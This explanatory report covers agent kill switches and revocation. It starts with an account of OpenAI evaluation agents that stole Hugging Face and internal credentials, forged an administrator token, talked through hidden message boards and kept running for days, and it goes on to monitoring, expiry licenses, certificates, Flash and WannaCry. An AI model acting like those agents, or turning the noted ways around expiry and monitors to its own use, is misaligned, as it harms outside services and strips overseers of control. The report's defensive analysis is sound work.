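On the morning of July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset on the site. It confirmed that the tokens worked and gave write access to the platform, then posted them on the message board for other agents to use. About 19 hours later, an agent uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers disclose secrets. Within half an hour, credentials for the company's production systems were also on the message board. By early on July 12, agents had administrator-level access to Hugging Face systems.

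If someone had revoked the 14 tokens on July 10, the agents would have needed another way to upload the dataset. Only Hugging Face or the tokens' owners could have revoked them, and neither knew that the agents had them. The message board containing the tokens was on OpenAI's server, but OpenAI's responders had not yet discovered it. Even if they had, the company could only have asked Hugging Face to revoke the tokens.

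Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and had begun replacing others as a precaution. Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the attack, but a service can cancel its own credentials without knowing who is using them. The measures in the previous section, by contrast, all require the model's provider to act. Hugging Face also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in and rebuilt the compromised servers. If it had only revoked credentials, the agents might have collected new ones in the same way.

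Revocation works poorly against forged tokens. A service that verifies tokens by their signature will accept a token from anyone who has the signing key. The issuer has no record of a forged token, so it cannot revoke that token individually. It has to replace the key, which also invalidates every legitimate token signed with the old one. On July 13, agents stole Artifactory's signing key and used it to make themselves an administrator token. OpenAI had not discovered the theft by July 19, when agents running a different internal model found the stolen key material in a readable part of Artifactory, where earlier agents had left it, and used it to regain administrator access.

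### July 19 and 20

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity at 12:03 UTC on July 19. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's cloud credential store, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The company started revoking affected credentials that day, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which the programmer Simon Willison compiled from OpenAI's Black Hat talk. Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

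Later that day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack it had disclosed on July 16. OpenAI learned from this reply that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack. Three days earlier, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

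OpenAI then used its control over the computers to stop the agents, but it took days to find every running copy. It blocked ExploitGym from running on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all workloads using the research model's family. On July 25, the company stopped all training and inference related to the research model. It later found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut that down on July 29.

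### Pausing within the hour

During the incident, agents often used credentials for days before anyone revoked them. Faster revocation would not have helped much without faster detection, so many of OpenAI's later changes concern monitoring.

The new system begins with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), these classifiers pass suspicious activity to more powerful automated reviewers, which check the agent's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity reaches the system. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and the responders then have 30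 minutes to clear the alert or pause the activity.

Even if both stages meet their targets, an agent can therefore run for an hour after its activity reaches the monitors. In July, an hour was enough for agents to upload the malicious dataset and share the credentials it exposed. But if the rule had applied to the July 19 alert, a pause would have been due at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

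OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents were often blunt in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. One described its attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" before considering whether to continue. But OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and new kinds of misconduct may be harder to detect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing that the chain of thought does not always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told Fortune that the company had designed its training to minimize the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought.

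The new rule might not have changed the decision of June 27. That alert was genuine, and responders correctly traced it to agents misusing Artifactory, but they did not consider it serious enough to stop the run. Under the new rule, staff might still dismiss an alert as false because they think they know the cause. OpenAI is also writing criteria for which behaviors require escalation and specifying who may order a pause, which should make that mistake less likely.

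OpenAI is building a system that would work as a dead-man switch, ending an evaluation if paged staff do not respond within a short time. It would protect against a missed page, but not against staff who respond in time and mistakenly let the agents continue.

### Identifying the right agent

Commercial kill switches such as MuleSoft's, described earlier, let an operator block a single agent's credentials. The vendor's claims about stopping an agent apply only once someone has identified which agent to stop. Identifying it is difficult when agents share a credential, as they did at OpenAI, because the credential does not show which agent sent a request. On June 27 and July 19, responders traced the activity to ExploitGym evaluations, and that finding would have been enough to justify stopping all of those evaluations.

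OpenAI is developing controls that halt evaluations by workload, agent type or task. These would let responders act before identifying an individual agent, but they would also interrupt agents that had done nothing wrong. Such interruptions matter little in testing, where the company can run an evaluation again. A business that uses hundreds of agents to serve customers would be more reluctant to use these controls.

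On August 20, the NCSC advised giving each agent a distinct identity, among other measures, according to SC Magazine UK. It also recommended network controls that allow only connections on an approved list. The agency's earlier guidance advises organizations to revoke elevated access as soon as an agent finishes the task that required it, Infosecurity Magazine reports. The agency considers an agent unready for deployment if the organization cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. The NCSC plans to replace its interim August advice with formal guidance, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

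Giving each agent its own identity makes it easier to trace the agent and to revoke its credentials without affecting others. This helps only while the agent uses that identity. At Hugging Face, the agents first appeared as the ordinary users whose tokens they had found, so separate identities at OpenAI would not have helped Hugging Face identify them.

### What survives when the parent loses its key

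An agent can also pass its authority to other programs. Suppose the wholesaler's agent works with the owner's permission and is the parent of three sub-agents. The first sub-agent reads the mailbox with the parent's key. The second writes to suppliers with its own token, which the parent obtained and which expires at noon. The third checks stock for both the parent and the warehouse manager, who has authorized it separately. At 9:55 a.m., the parent instructs the bank to pay an invoice at 5 p.m., and the bank accepts. The owner revokes the parent's key at 10:00 a.m.

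| | After the key is revoked | What a complete shutdown of the owner's grant requires |
|---|---|---|
| Parent agent | Keeps running, but services refuse its key once the revocation reaches them | End its tasks and any other access it has under the grant |
| Mail reader | Loses the mailbox once the mail service refuses the key | Confirm that the mail service now refuses the grant |
| Supplier agent | Can write to suppliers until noon | Cancel its token and anything it has delegated |
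| Stock checker | Keeps working for both people | Continue only under the warehouse manager's permission |
| Queued payment | Leaves at 5 p.m. | Record that the bank accepted it before the shutdown, and cancel it separately if possible |

Telling the parent to cancel its work would not guarantee that the work it had delegated stops either. Zhu and Wang examine two standards for agent software, MCP, which connects models to tools, and A2A, which lets agents work together. In both, cancellation is cooperative. A successful reply means that the recipient has accepted or attempted the cancellation, but work it has already passed on may continue.

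Zhu and Wang propose a condition called *root-scoped authorization quiescence* for when a grant has really ended. The *root* is the original grant, here the owner's permission to the parent agent. The grant is quiescent when no registered service will accept a new protected action that relies on it, and there is an exact record of every relevant action that services accepted before they stopped accepting new ones. The condition is "root-scoped" because it applies to one grant only, so the stock checker can remain active under the warehouse manager's permission. Quiescence does not reverse completed actions, and a payment that the bank has already accepted can still go out.

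### How the protocol works

The protocol gives each version of a grant a label, *a* = (*r*, *e*, *h*), where *r* identifies the root, *e* is a version number called an epoch, and *h* is a digital fingerprint of the grant. To begin a shutdown, a central ledger retires *a* and advances the epoch to *e* + 1. From then on, no one can issue or extend authority under *a*. In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of services and communication channels that work done under the grant can reach, and the list of messages already in transit between them.

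This step, called the *cut*, does not stop programs that already have authority. Each service must also install a *fence*, a local barrier after which it refuses any request that relies on *a*. Services receive notice of the cut at different times, so one may accept a request after the cut but before its own fence. The protocol allows this if the service provides a signed receipt showing that it accepted the request before its fence.

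Each service and system running agents then searches for anything that could keep the old authority in use, such as a sub-task, a derived token, a timer or a queued message. It must close each item, show that the action was committed before the fence, or move the item to another valid grant. In the example, the bank made its last authorization check at 9:55, so it issues a receipt for the payment. If the bank checked again at 5 p.m., the fence would block the payment.

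A task can't always move to another grant, because some tasks need several permissions at once. For each task *x*, the protocol records Σ(*x*), the collection of smallest sets of grants that would authorize it. Let *b* be the warehouse manager's grant. If either *a* or *b* is enough for the stock checker, Σ(*x*) = {{*a*}, {*b*}}, and the checker can continue under {*b*} when *a* ends. If it needs both, Σ(*x*) = {{*a*, *b*}}, and it has to stop when *a* ends. A list of the two grants would not distinguish these cases. The move must leave the task unchanged, so an agent cannot use the move to gain wider permissions.

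A message in transit between services can still be missed. One service may correctly report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may correctly report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. The protocol therefore gives every handoff a unique identifier and requires each sent message to match exactly one final outcome: the recipient accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.

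A verifier combines the signed reports into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and the grant can no longer lead to a new protected action. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something still live. The verdict is "indeterminate" if evidence is missing or contradictory, and waiting alone never changes it to "quiescent".

### Results and limits

Zhu and Wang prove that, under their stated assumptions, the protocol does not declare a grant quiescent while it can still authorize a new protected action. They also tested an implementation without connecting it to any outside provider. The implementation still accepted an action scheduled earlier in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that made the cut without installing fences. It rejected the action in two runs with both a cut and fences, in one with a restart, and in one with an outdated process.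 All 17 test outcomes matched the ones they had specified. A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected 44 altered versions that broke the protocol's rules.

The tests are good evidence that the implementation follows its design, but they do not show how well it would work with real banks or cloud companies. The safety proofs rest on nine assumptions, including that the list of services and channels is complete and that an attacker cannot forge signatures. OpenAI's agents would have violated both in July, since they reached outside services with strangers' credentials and used a stolen key to sign their own tokens. Zhu and Wang explicitly state that their guarantee does not cover routes missing from the list.

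The protocol suits the wholesaler better, whose agents use a few known services. Even there, the bank would have to install a fence and provide receipts. If the bank offered no reliable way to check, block or account for pending instructions, the verdict would stay indeterminate, and the owner would have to telephone the bank about the payment.

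## Permission that expires unless renewed: web certificates and Adobe Flash

An expiring permission ends even if nobody notices a reason to revoke it, but this helps less the longer the permission lasts. Some of the tokens that OpenAI's agents obtained had expiry dates a year away, which is too far off to give much protection.

Every website with a secure connection relies on a certificate that expires, and the companies that issue and check certificates have spent years shortening how long they last. The arithmetic behind those shorter lifetimes also applies to an agent's license.

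### License length and run-on time

Suppose a heartbeat license lasts *L* hours and the system renews it every *r* hours, where *r* is less than *L*. Each renewal resets the license to the full *L* hours. When the owner stops granting renewals, the last one happened between zero and *r* hours earlier. The run-on time is the time left on the license, which is between *L* − *r* and *L* hours.

The same numbers determine how long the renewal server can be down before it stops systems that should keep running. The worst time for an outage to start is just before a renewal is due, when the license has only *L* − *r* hours left. A system that keeps retrying keeps running through any outage shorter than that.

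With a 24-hour license and renewal every six hours, the system stops 18 to 24 hours after renewals end. It tolerates an outage of up to 18 hours, but only if it retries between scheduled renewals. If it tried only every six hours, an outage of slightly more than 12 hours could make it miss three attempts in a row, and the fourth would come too late.

A one-hour license with renewal every 15 minutes cuts the run-on time to between 45 and 60 minutes. But the system is guaranteed to tolerate an outage of only 45 minutes, and it contacts the server 96 times a day instead of four. The longest run-on time always exceeds the guaranteed outage tolerance by the renewal interval, *r*. Renewing more often narrows this gap but cannot eliminate it, because a system that receives no renewal cannot tell whether the owner has stopped renewing or the server has broken down.

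The server can remove the ambiguity by replying with a signed refusal. A system that stops when it receives one runs for at most *r* hours after the owner's decision, which is six hours in the first example and 15 minutes in the second. But the refusal is a kill signal, so anyone who can block it can keep the system running, but only until the license expires.

The system's clock may differ from the issuer's by up to *ε*. A slow clock extends the license and a fast one shortens it, so the run-on time lies between *L* − *r* − *ε* and *L* + *ε*. A grace period of length *g* adds *g* to both bounds and to the outage tolerance. For shutdown purposes, a grace period is the same as a longer license, except that the system can use that time to warn people that it is about to stop.

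| License | Run-on time after renewals end | Outage tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, renewed every 6 hours | 18 to 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 1 hour, renewed every 15 minutes | 45 to 60 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour, renewed every 15 minutes, with a clock error of up to 5 minutes and a 30-minute grace period | 70 to 95 minutes | 70 minutes |

Anyone who can set the clock back at will can escape these limits by making one license last indefinitely. A program can record the latest time it has read from the clock and stop if the clock later shows an earlier one. But the record is on the same machine as the clock, and whoever controls the machine can usually replace the record with an old copy. It is safer for another machine to check the expiry date against its own clock.

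### A heartbeat license for desktop software

The chipmaker NXP used a heartbeat license for LPCXpresso IDE Pro, a program for writing software for its chips. The customer activated the program over the internet, and the program then regularly contacted a license server to check the license's status. If these checks failed repeatedly, the license became inactive and the customer had to activate it again. A brief network fault therefore did not interrupt anyone's work, but a customer who deliberately blocked the checks could also keep working until enough of them had failed.

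NXP offered offline activation to customers whose computers could never go online, for security reasons or because they were in remote places. The program produced a license file, which the customer carried to a connected computer and uploaded to the license server. The customer then brought back an encrypted activation file. A machine activated this way kept working when the exchange failed, so NXP could not stop it remotely while it stayed offline.

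NXP limited the exemption to machines that stayed offline while the program was running. If one connected to the internet, its license became an ordinary one, and the exchange applied from then on. Taking the machine offline again required another offline activation. Most agents could not use such an exemption, because they need a network to do their work. An agent running a copy of the model on an isolated network could, and its operator would have the same good reasons to request one.

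### Why browsers accept a certificate they cannot check

A web certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name. A *certificate authority* (CA), an organization that browser makers trust to verify this, issues the certificate with a start date and an end date. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the CA's signature, the name and the dates, and shows a warning if the certificate has expired.

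Someone who steals the private key can impersonate the site to any visitor whose traffic they can intercept, for example on a café's wireless network. The CA can revoke the certificate, but the visitor's browser has to receive that information. For many years the main way to check while a page loaded was the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the browser sends the CA a query about the certificate.

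These queries often failed. CAs and browser makers set the rules for certificates through the CA/Browser Forum. Its 2025 decision, *Ballot SC081v3*, describes pages that need dozens of queries because they load content from many domains. Some queries time out, and the browser either makes the visitor wait or gives up on the check. Browsers generally let the page load when no answer came. If they had failed closed, a fault at one large CA would have blocked every site that used its certificates.

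That choice made the check useless against the attack it was meant to stop. To exploit a stolen key, an attacker has to control the visitor's connection, and can then usually block the query to the CA as well. The browser receives no answer, accepts the revoked certificate and loads the false site.

Browser makers have reduced this problem by collecting lists of revoked certificates in advance and distributing them with routine updates. An attacker then has to block the updates too, and for much longer. Revocation still depends on someone reporting the theft and the CA acting on it. The rules require CAs to revoke within 24 hours in some cases, but the CA/Browser Forum concedes that they do not consistently do so, even when everyone knows which certificates are affected.

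A browser can check whether a certificate has expired without sending a query, because it already has the end date and a clock. The Forum considers browsers "incredibly" reliable at enforcing these dates. Expiry also deals with problems that nobody reports. For instance, when a domain changes hands, the previous owner may still have a valid certificate for it, and the new owner may not know there is anything to revoke. Similarly, an agent may keep its permissions after the employee who set it up has left.

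### From five years to six days

The Forum's first rules let a certificate last 60 months. By 2025 the limit was 398 days, and in April of that year the Forum voted to reduce it to 47. Of the 30 certificate issuers that voted, 25 supported the change and five abstained. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the new limits as 200 days from March 15, 2026, 100 days from March 15, 2027, and 47 days from March 15, 2029. The first reduction took effect on schedule, according to Richard Hicks' *47-Day TLS Certificates*.

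The ballot also reduces how long a CA may reuse evidence that an applicant controls a domain, from a maximum of 398 days to 10. Without this change, a CA could have kept renewing a 47-day certificate based on a check it had made a year earlier. Frequent renewals do little for safety if the issuer doesn't recheck each time whether the holder should still have permission.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues certificates free of charge, has gone further. It closed its OCSP service on August 6, 2025, and now publishes revocations only as lists. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since each query showed the CA which site a visitor at a particular internet address was opening. The service was also expensive to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak that year, or more than 140,000 a second. Google Trust Services, Google's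 certificate authority, also planned to drop OCSP but postponed this to May 1, 2026, because some users needed more time (*OCSP Support Update*, 2025).

In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, or about six and a half days, available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) describes revocation as unreliable and presents the shorter lifetime as a way to depend on it less. As a reply in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *6 day certificates!?* points out, industry rules do not require CAs to offer revocation for certificates this short-lived. With OCSP, browsers had to contact the CA as people visited sites. With six-day certificates, the site instead contacts the CA every few days on behalf of all its visitors.

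Suppose a site renews its 160-hour certificate every 80 hours. Someone who steals the key and certificate can use them for at most 160 hours, even if browsers never receive notice of the theft. But the site goes down if it cannot renew for slightly more than 80 hours. Operators who renew by hand could not keep up with this schedule, so Let's Encrypt has left these certificates optional. The lifetime of its standard certificates will fall from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

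Even six days is far too long for an agent that is causing damage, as the speed of the Hugging Face breach showed.

### The day Firefox's add-ons stopped

Expiry is dependable enough that it can stop millions of programs by accident. Shortly after 1 a.m. UTC on May 4, 2019, a certificate belonging to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, expired. Firefox then began disabling its users' add-ons, small programs that do things such as block advertisements or manage tabs. More than 15,000 add-ons existed at the time.

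Firefox accepts an add-on only if a chain of signatures connects it to a *root certificate* built into the browser. Every few years, Mozilla uses the root to sign an *intermediate certificate*. It uses the intermediate to sign a separate certificate for each add-on, then uses that certificate to sign the add-on. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), nearly all add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate, so they became invalid at the same time when it expired.

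The *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) explains that the Mozilla teams running the signing systems knew the certificate was about to expire and that a replacement already existed. They saw no urgency because they believed Firefox ignored the dates on signing certificates. Mozilla had turned off that check for individual add-ons' certificates after an earlier incident, but Firefox still checked the dates on the intermediate certificate. Nobody had tested Firefox with its clock set to a future date.

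The add-ons stopped at different times because each copy of Firefox checked them about once every 24 hours, at its own time of day. If a system checks its license only every *c* hours, the longest run-on time in the earlier formula rises from *L* to *L* + *c*. Here the delay helped, because it gave Mozilla time to send out an emergency change that suspended the check in browsers that had not yet run it.

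Engineers worked on two repairs at once. One would have made Firefox validate certificates against an earlier date. The other, which they chose, was a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. Existing signatures still matched that key, so the add-ons became valid again without anyone having to re-sign 15,000 of them.

The root key was stored on a secure offline device, and an engineer had to drive to it. The first few certificates were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla began shipping the fix less than nine hours after it learned of the problem, and most users received it 6 to 12 hours after that.

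Mozilla sent the repair through a system intended for experiments because it checked for new material every six hours, while the alternative for delivering code checked every 12. The faster system worked only for people who had agreed to send Mozilla data about their use of the browser, so some users had to turn on data collection to get their add-ons back. It could not reach Firefox on Android or very old versions. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) reports eight versions of the repair and six new releases of Firefox over the following weeks. Some users permanently lost data stored by their add-ons.

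An owner who relies on expiry therefore needs a way to reach systems that have stopped by mistake. That repair channel can also be misused. Mozilla used Firefox updates both to suspend the check and to supply a new certificate, and an intruder who could update a company's agents in the same way could keep them running after the owner had let their licenses lapse.

### A date inside the program

Adobe announced in 2017 that it would retire Flash Player, a browser plug-in for animation, video and games that had a long history of security flaws. It ended support on December 31, 2020, and blocked Flash content from January 12, 2021. According to Data Horde's *A Preview of the Flash Kill Switch*, versions released since mid-2020 already contained the blocking date, so Adobe did not need to send a signal that day. When a page tried to load Flash content, the plug-in checked the computer's clock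 and, if the date had passed, displayed an information button instead. Content already open continued to work until the user reloaded the page.

Flash's built-in cutoff date worked as an expiring license without a heartbeat. Adobe had no renewals to withhold, and it could change the date only by getting users to install another version. But Adobe did not need to know where the copies were, because each one carried the date.

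Adobe also allowed exceptions. Company administrators could list websites where the latest version would still play Flash content, although Adobe strongly discouraged this. Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL* explains that a partner company continued to distribute and maintain Flash in mainland China.

Soon after 8 a.m. on January 12, staff at a railway depot in the Chinese city of Dalian found they could no longer use their dispatch system, which depended on Flash. The depot later published a minute-by-minute account of the next 20 hours, which TechNode (2021) translated in part. Staff tried to restore an older version of Flash from backups. Most computers were working again by 10 p.m., but then automatic updates installed the newer version and disabled Flash again. The team permanently repaired the first station at about 1 a.m. and the last a few hours later. HotHardware's *Adobe Finally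 Kills Flash* reports that the older version came from a backup computer that had been offline and so had never received the end date.

Accounts of the effect on trains conflict. Apple Daily's *As Adobe Flash stops running, so do some railroads in China* (2021) claimed that the city's railways shut down completely. After the depot's own account spread online, the depot deleted it and posted a statement that only some newer computers had been affected and that trains had run normally. The depot had an obvious reason to play down the trouble, but its original account was about screens and printers and does not show that the whole network stopped. Staff got Flash working again by installing an older copy, which none of the accounts disputes.

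They needed only a copy made before Adobe added the date check and a way to keep the updates from returning, so they did not have to understand how the check worked. Someone with more skill could have removed the check from a current copy, as people did with the domain check in WannaCry.

The operator of a website with an expired certificate has no such remedy. The server still works, but visitors' browsers check the certificate against their own clocks and warn people away, so setting back the server's clock or reinstalling last year's software doesn't help. A visitor may be able to click past the warning, but the operator cannot do that for them. Unlike a program that has to stop itself when it expires, a certificate relies on other people's machines to enforce its expiry.

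Firefox's add-ons fall between these cases. The browser checked their dates for them, but it ran on the user's computer. A user determined to keep an add-on could have changed the clock or installed a modified browser, though very few would have known how.

### Tokens and date checks for agents

An agent's access token works like a web certificate. Suppose the wholesaler's bank accepts one-hour tokens and the agent gets a new one every 15 minutes. If the owner stops the renewals at 10 a.m., the bank will start rejecting the agent's instructions between 10:45 and 11:00, because the agent's last token will have expired by the bank's clock. The agent cannot change this by setting back the clock on its own server or by restoring an earlier version of itself.

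This works only if someone or something withholds the renewal. Many programs renew their tokens automatically as long as they hold a valid refresh token, so expiry doesn't stop them. The wholesaler could make renewal depend on facts the agent doesn't control, such as whether that day's payments are below a limit or whether an employee has approved the agent's work that morning. If the employee falls ill and nobody takes over, the payments stop.

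The permissions can last for different periods. The bank token should expire quickly, because an hour of double payments may cost the wholesaler far more than an hour's delay in paying invoices. A token that only lets the agent read stock levels could last a day, so the warehouse could keep working if the renewal server failed for an afternoon.

A date check in the agent's own software works like Flash's end date. Suppose the wholesaler sets up an extra agent for the Christmas season, with January 31 written into its harness as the last day. A forgotten copy on an old server would stop then too, because every copy contains the date check. The check is a poor defense against anyone who wants to keep the agent running, since the machine running the agent also holds the clock, the date and any older backups.

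A company can use both controls and should test them before the expiration dates. Saint-Andre and Miller recommend setting the clocks on selected test machines to future dates, which would have exposed Firefox's problem months in advance. The wholesaler could use the same test to check whether the agent stops on February 1 and whether the bank rejects the agent's token on time.

An agent that runs on a local copy of its model can keep computing after its token expires. To make the computing depend on someone else's permission, the developer has to withhold something the model needs to run, such as a decryption key or a license that the chip enforces.

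## WannaCry's domain check, an accidental kill switch

Every copy of the original WannaCry contained a check that could stop it, much as the last versions of Flash contained an end date. WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. It was also ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, in this case $300 in Bitcoin. It began spreading on the morning of May 12, 2017, through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. Mackenzie reports in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service.

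### How the check worked

When a copy started on a new computer, it first tried to connect to a web address, a long string of random-looking letters that nobody had registered. If it connected, the copy exited. Otherwise, it installed itself, encrypted files and looked for more computers to attack.

A successful connection acted as a kill signal. The check failed open, because a copy of the worm that got no answer for any reason carried on. Any answer was enough to stop it, even a page refusing access, according to Stevens (2017) in *Quickpost*. Unlike a heartbeat license, which accepts only signed replies, this check accepted a reply from any server, so anyone who registered the address could stop the worm.

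Each copy of the worm checked the address only when it started. Kryptos Logic, the security company that came to control the address, reports in its account *WannaCry* that the worm restarted whenever the computer did, stopped looking for victims after 24 hours, and stayed idle until the next restart. A copy already running when the address went live could therefore keep spreading for up to a day.

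### The afternoon of May 12

Marcus Hutchins, who wrote under the name MalwareTech, tracked botnets for Kryptos Logic. A *botnet* is a network of infected computers under one person's control, and many botnets receive instructions from a web address. When Hutchins found such an address unregistered, he registered it and pointed it at a *sinkhole*, a server that records which computers contact it. He had done this several thousand times in the previous year. When he ran a sample of WannaCry and saw it try to contact an unregistered address, he registered the address to track the infections.

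*How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes the confusion that followed. An analyst at Cisco's Talos security research group asked for the sample and could not get it to do anything. At about 6:30 p.m. in Britain, a colleague who had read the code told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just posted the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice on a test machine. It did nothing when it could reach the address, but encrypted the machine when he made the connection fail.

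Salim Neino, the company's chief executive, told Congress that his team found the check at about 10 a.m. Eastern Time, or 3 p.m. in Britain, and then registered the address (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). The worm had been spreading since about 8 a.m. UTC, so it ran unhindered for about six hours. It took the team another three hours or more to learn that registering the address had stopped the worm.

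By Monday, Kaspersky, another security company, was detecting a sixth as many attack attempts as on Friday. The drop was not due to the address alone, because many organizations spent the weekend installing Microsoft's patch.

### Deliberate stop or failed test

The United States blames North Korea for WannaCry, but the worm's authors have never explained the check. One theory is that they wanted a way to stop the worm if it got out of hand. They could have left the address unregistered while they were happy for the worm to spread, then registered it to make new copies exit. But anyone else could register it too. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, points out that researchers routinely register unclaimed addresses they find in malicious software, so somebody was bound to register this one quickly.

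The other theory is that the check was a test for sandboxes, which researchers also use to study malicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every connection request so that the program behaves as if it were online. An unregistered address should never answer, so an answer suggests that someone is studying the program, which then exits to hide what it does. Hutchins favors this theory and cites Necurs, another malicious program, which looks up five random addresses and exits if they all lead to the same place. Nobody can register those addresses in advance because they are random. Every copy of WannaCry checked the same fixed address, so after Hutchins registered it, copies everywhere exited as if they were in a sandbox.

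Neino and Mackenzie also think a sandbox test is more likely. Grooten finds neither theory satisfactory, because there are much better ways to build a kill switch or detect a sandbox. His objection is weaker if the worm's authors were careless or had not finished it. Hutchins later told Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, that the code showed many signs of being unfinished work that had escaped early. For example, the worm gave all its victims the same three Bitcoin addresses, so the authors could not tell who had paid. Authors who made that mistake could equally have botched a sandbox test or built a crude kill switch, but the precedent of Necurs makes the sandbox theory somewhat more convincing.

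Any condition that makes a program exit is a kill switch for whoever can cause that condition, whatever the program's developers intended. For example, an AI agent that exits whenever its logging server returns an error has a kill switch that its developer may not know about.

### What the switch could not do

Registering the address did not restore any files. *Ransomware* (2022), a study of attacks on Windows networks, notes that computers where the worm had already passed the check stayed infected and encrypted. A decryption tool appeared about a week later, after victims had already paid, restored their files from backups or wiped their machines. Estimates of how many systems the worm affected before the shutdown vary widely, even from the same company. Kryptos Logic wrote in May that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems by then, while Neino told Congress in June that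 it might have affected one to two million.

The switch also failed on many company networks where computers could reach the internet only through a proxy. Stevens tested the worm on such a network. It did not use the proxy, so it failed to connect and infected the computer. When he altered the worm to use the proxy, it connected and exited. The switch also didn't protect computers with no internet connection, which the worm could still reach from other machines on the local network.

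Ullrich (2017), in *WannaCry/WannaCrypt Ransomware Summary*, advised organizations with proxies to redirect the address to their own web server. This would stop new copies on their networks, but only because the check accepted an answer from any server.

He also warned them not to block the address. Security staff usually block any address that malicious software contacts, but blocking this one let the worm run. Kryptos Logic suspects that some internet providers and firewall operators made this mistake. One of Ullrich's readers reported that his Dutch provider had cut him off because his browser had looked up the address. If his computer had been infected, the provider would have cut the connection that could stop the worm.

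The switch also left the flaw in Windows unpatched. Kryptos Logic describes an organization where a single infection appeared on May 18. By May 25, the organization's computers had contacted the address almost 150,000 times, which Kryptos Logic took to mean at least 15,000 vulnerable machines. Because the worm kept exiting before it did visible damage, the organization may not have realized it needed to install the patch.

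### Keeping the address online

Anyone who could make the address unreachable could restart the worm's spread, and several people tried. Neino testified that unidentified people were constantly attacking his company to knock its systems offline. Some early attacks came from Mirai, a large botnet, which flooded the company's servers with traffic. BGR's *Hackers Are Trying To Bring The WannaCry Ransomware Back From The Dead* notes that a successful attack would not have revived every infection immediately, because copies stopped looking for victims after 24 hours. But any copy that started while the address was down would have begun spreading.

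Police also seized two of the researchers' servers in France because of confusion over whether the address was helping the worm to spread, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Pixel Envy's *WannaCry, Two Years Later*. Hutchins told Rhysider that investigators in several countries suspected him of writing WannaCry, because he controlled the only address in its code.

Kryptos Logic later moved the address to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from such floods, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*. Someone also has to keep renewing the address. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* (2019) warns that harmful copies could start spreading again if the registration lapsed.

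### New addresses, then no check at all

New versions appeared within two days. On May 14, the security researcher Matt Suiche received a copy that used a slightly different address. He found and registered the new address in less than a minute, which soon stopped the worm on about 10,000 machines in 76 countries, according to his post *WannaCry* (msuiche, 2017). The next day, the security company Check Point registered a third address and saw about one connection a second (Check Point Research, *WannaCry*, 2017). Kryptos Logic thought that someone with basic skills had edited the original program, and was puzzled that they had kept a check.

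A copy without a working check also turned up on May 14. Kaspersky found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but had not seen it on any customer's computer. The code meant to run after a successful connection was still there, so Suiche concluded that someone had edited the compiled program instead of rebuilding it from source code. This version could spread but not encrypt anything, because the archive holding the ransomware was corrupt. Suiche expected the attackers to fix this soon.

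### The Sophos study

More than a year later, that broken file was the most common version of WannaCry that Sophos detected. Mackenzie studied the 5,140,172 detections from October 1 to December 31, 2018. Sophos recorded a detection each time its software blocked the worm's main file from landing on a customer's unpatched computer, and many were repeated attacks on the same machines.

The detections involved 12,481 different files. He had expected to find the original file, since the worm copies itself without changes, but it accounted for only 40 detections, few enough to have come from researchers' tests. Three files made up half of all detections, and ten made up two-thirds. Another 12,005 files appeared fewer than 100 times each.

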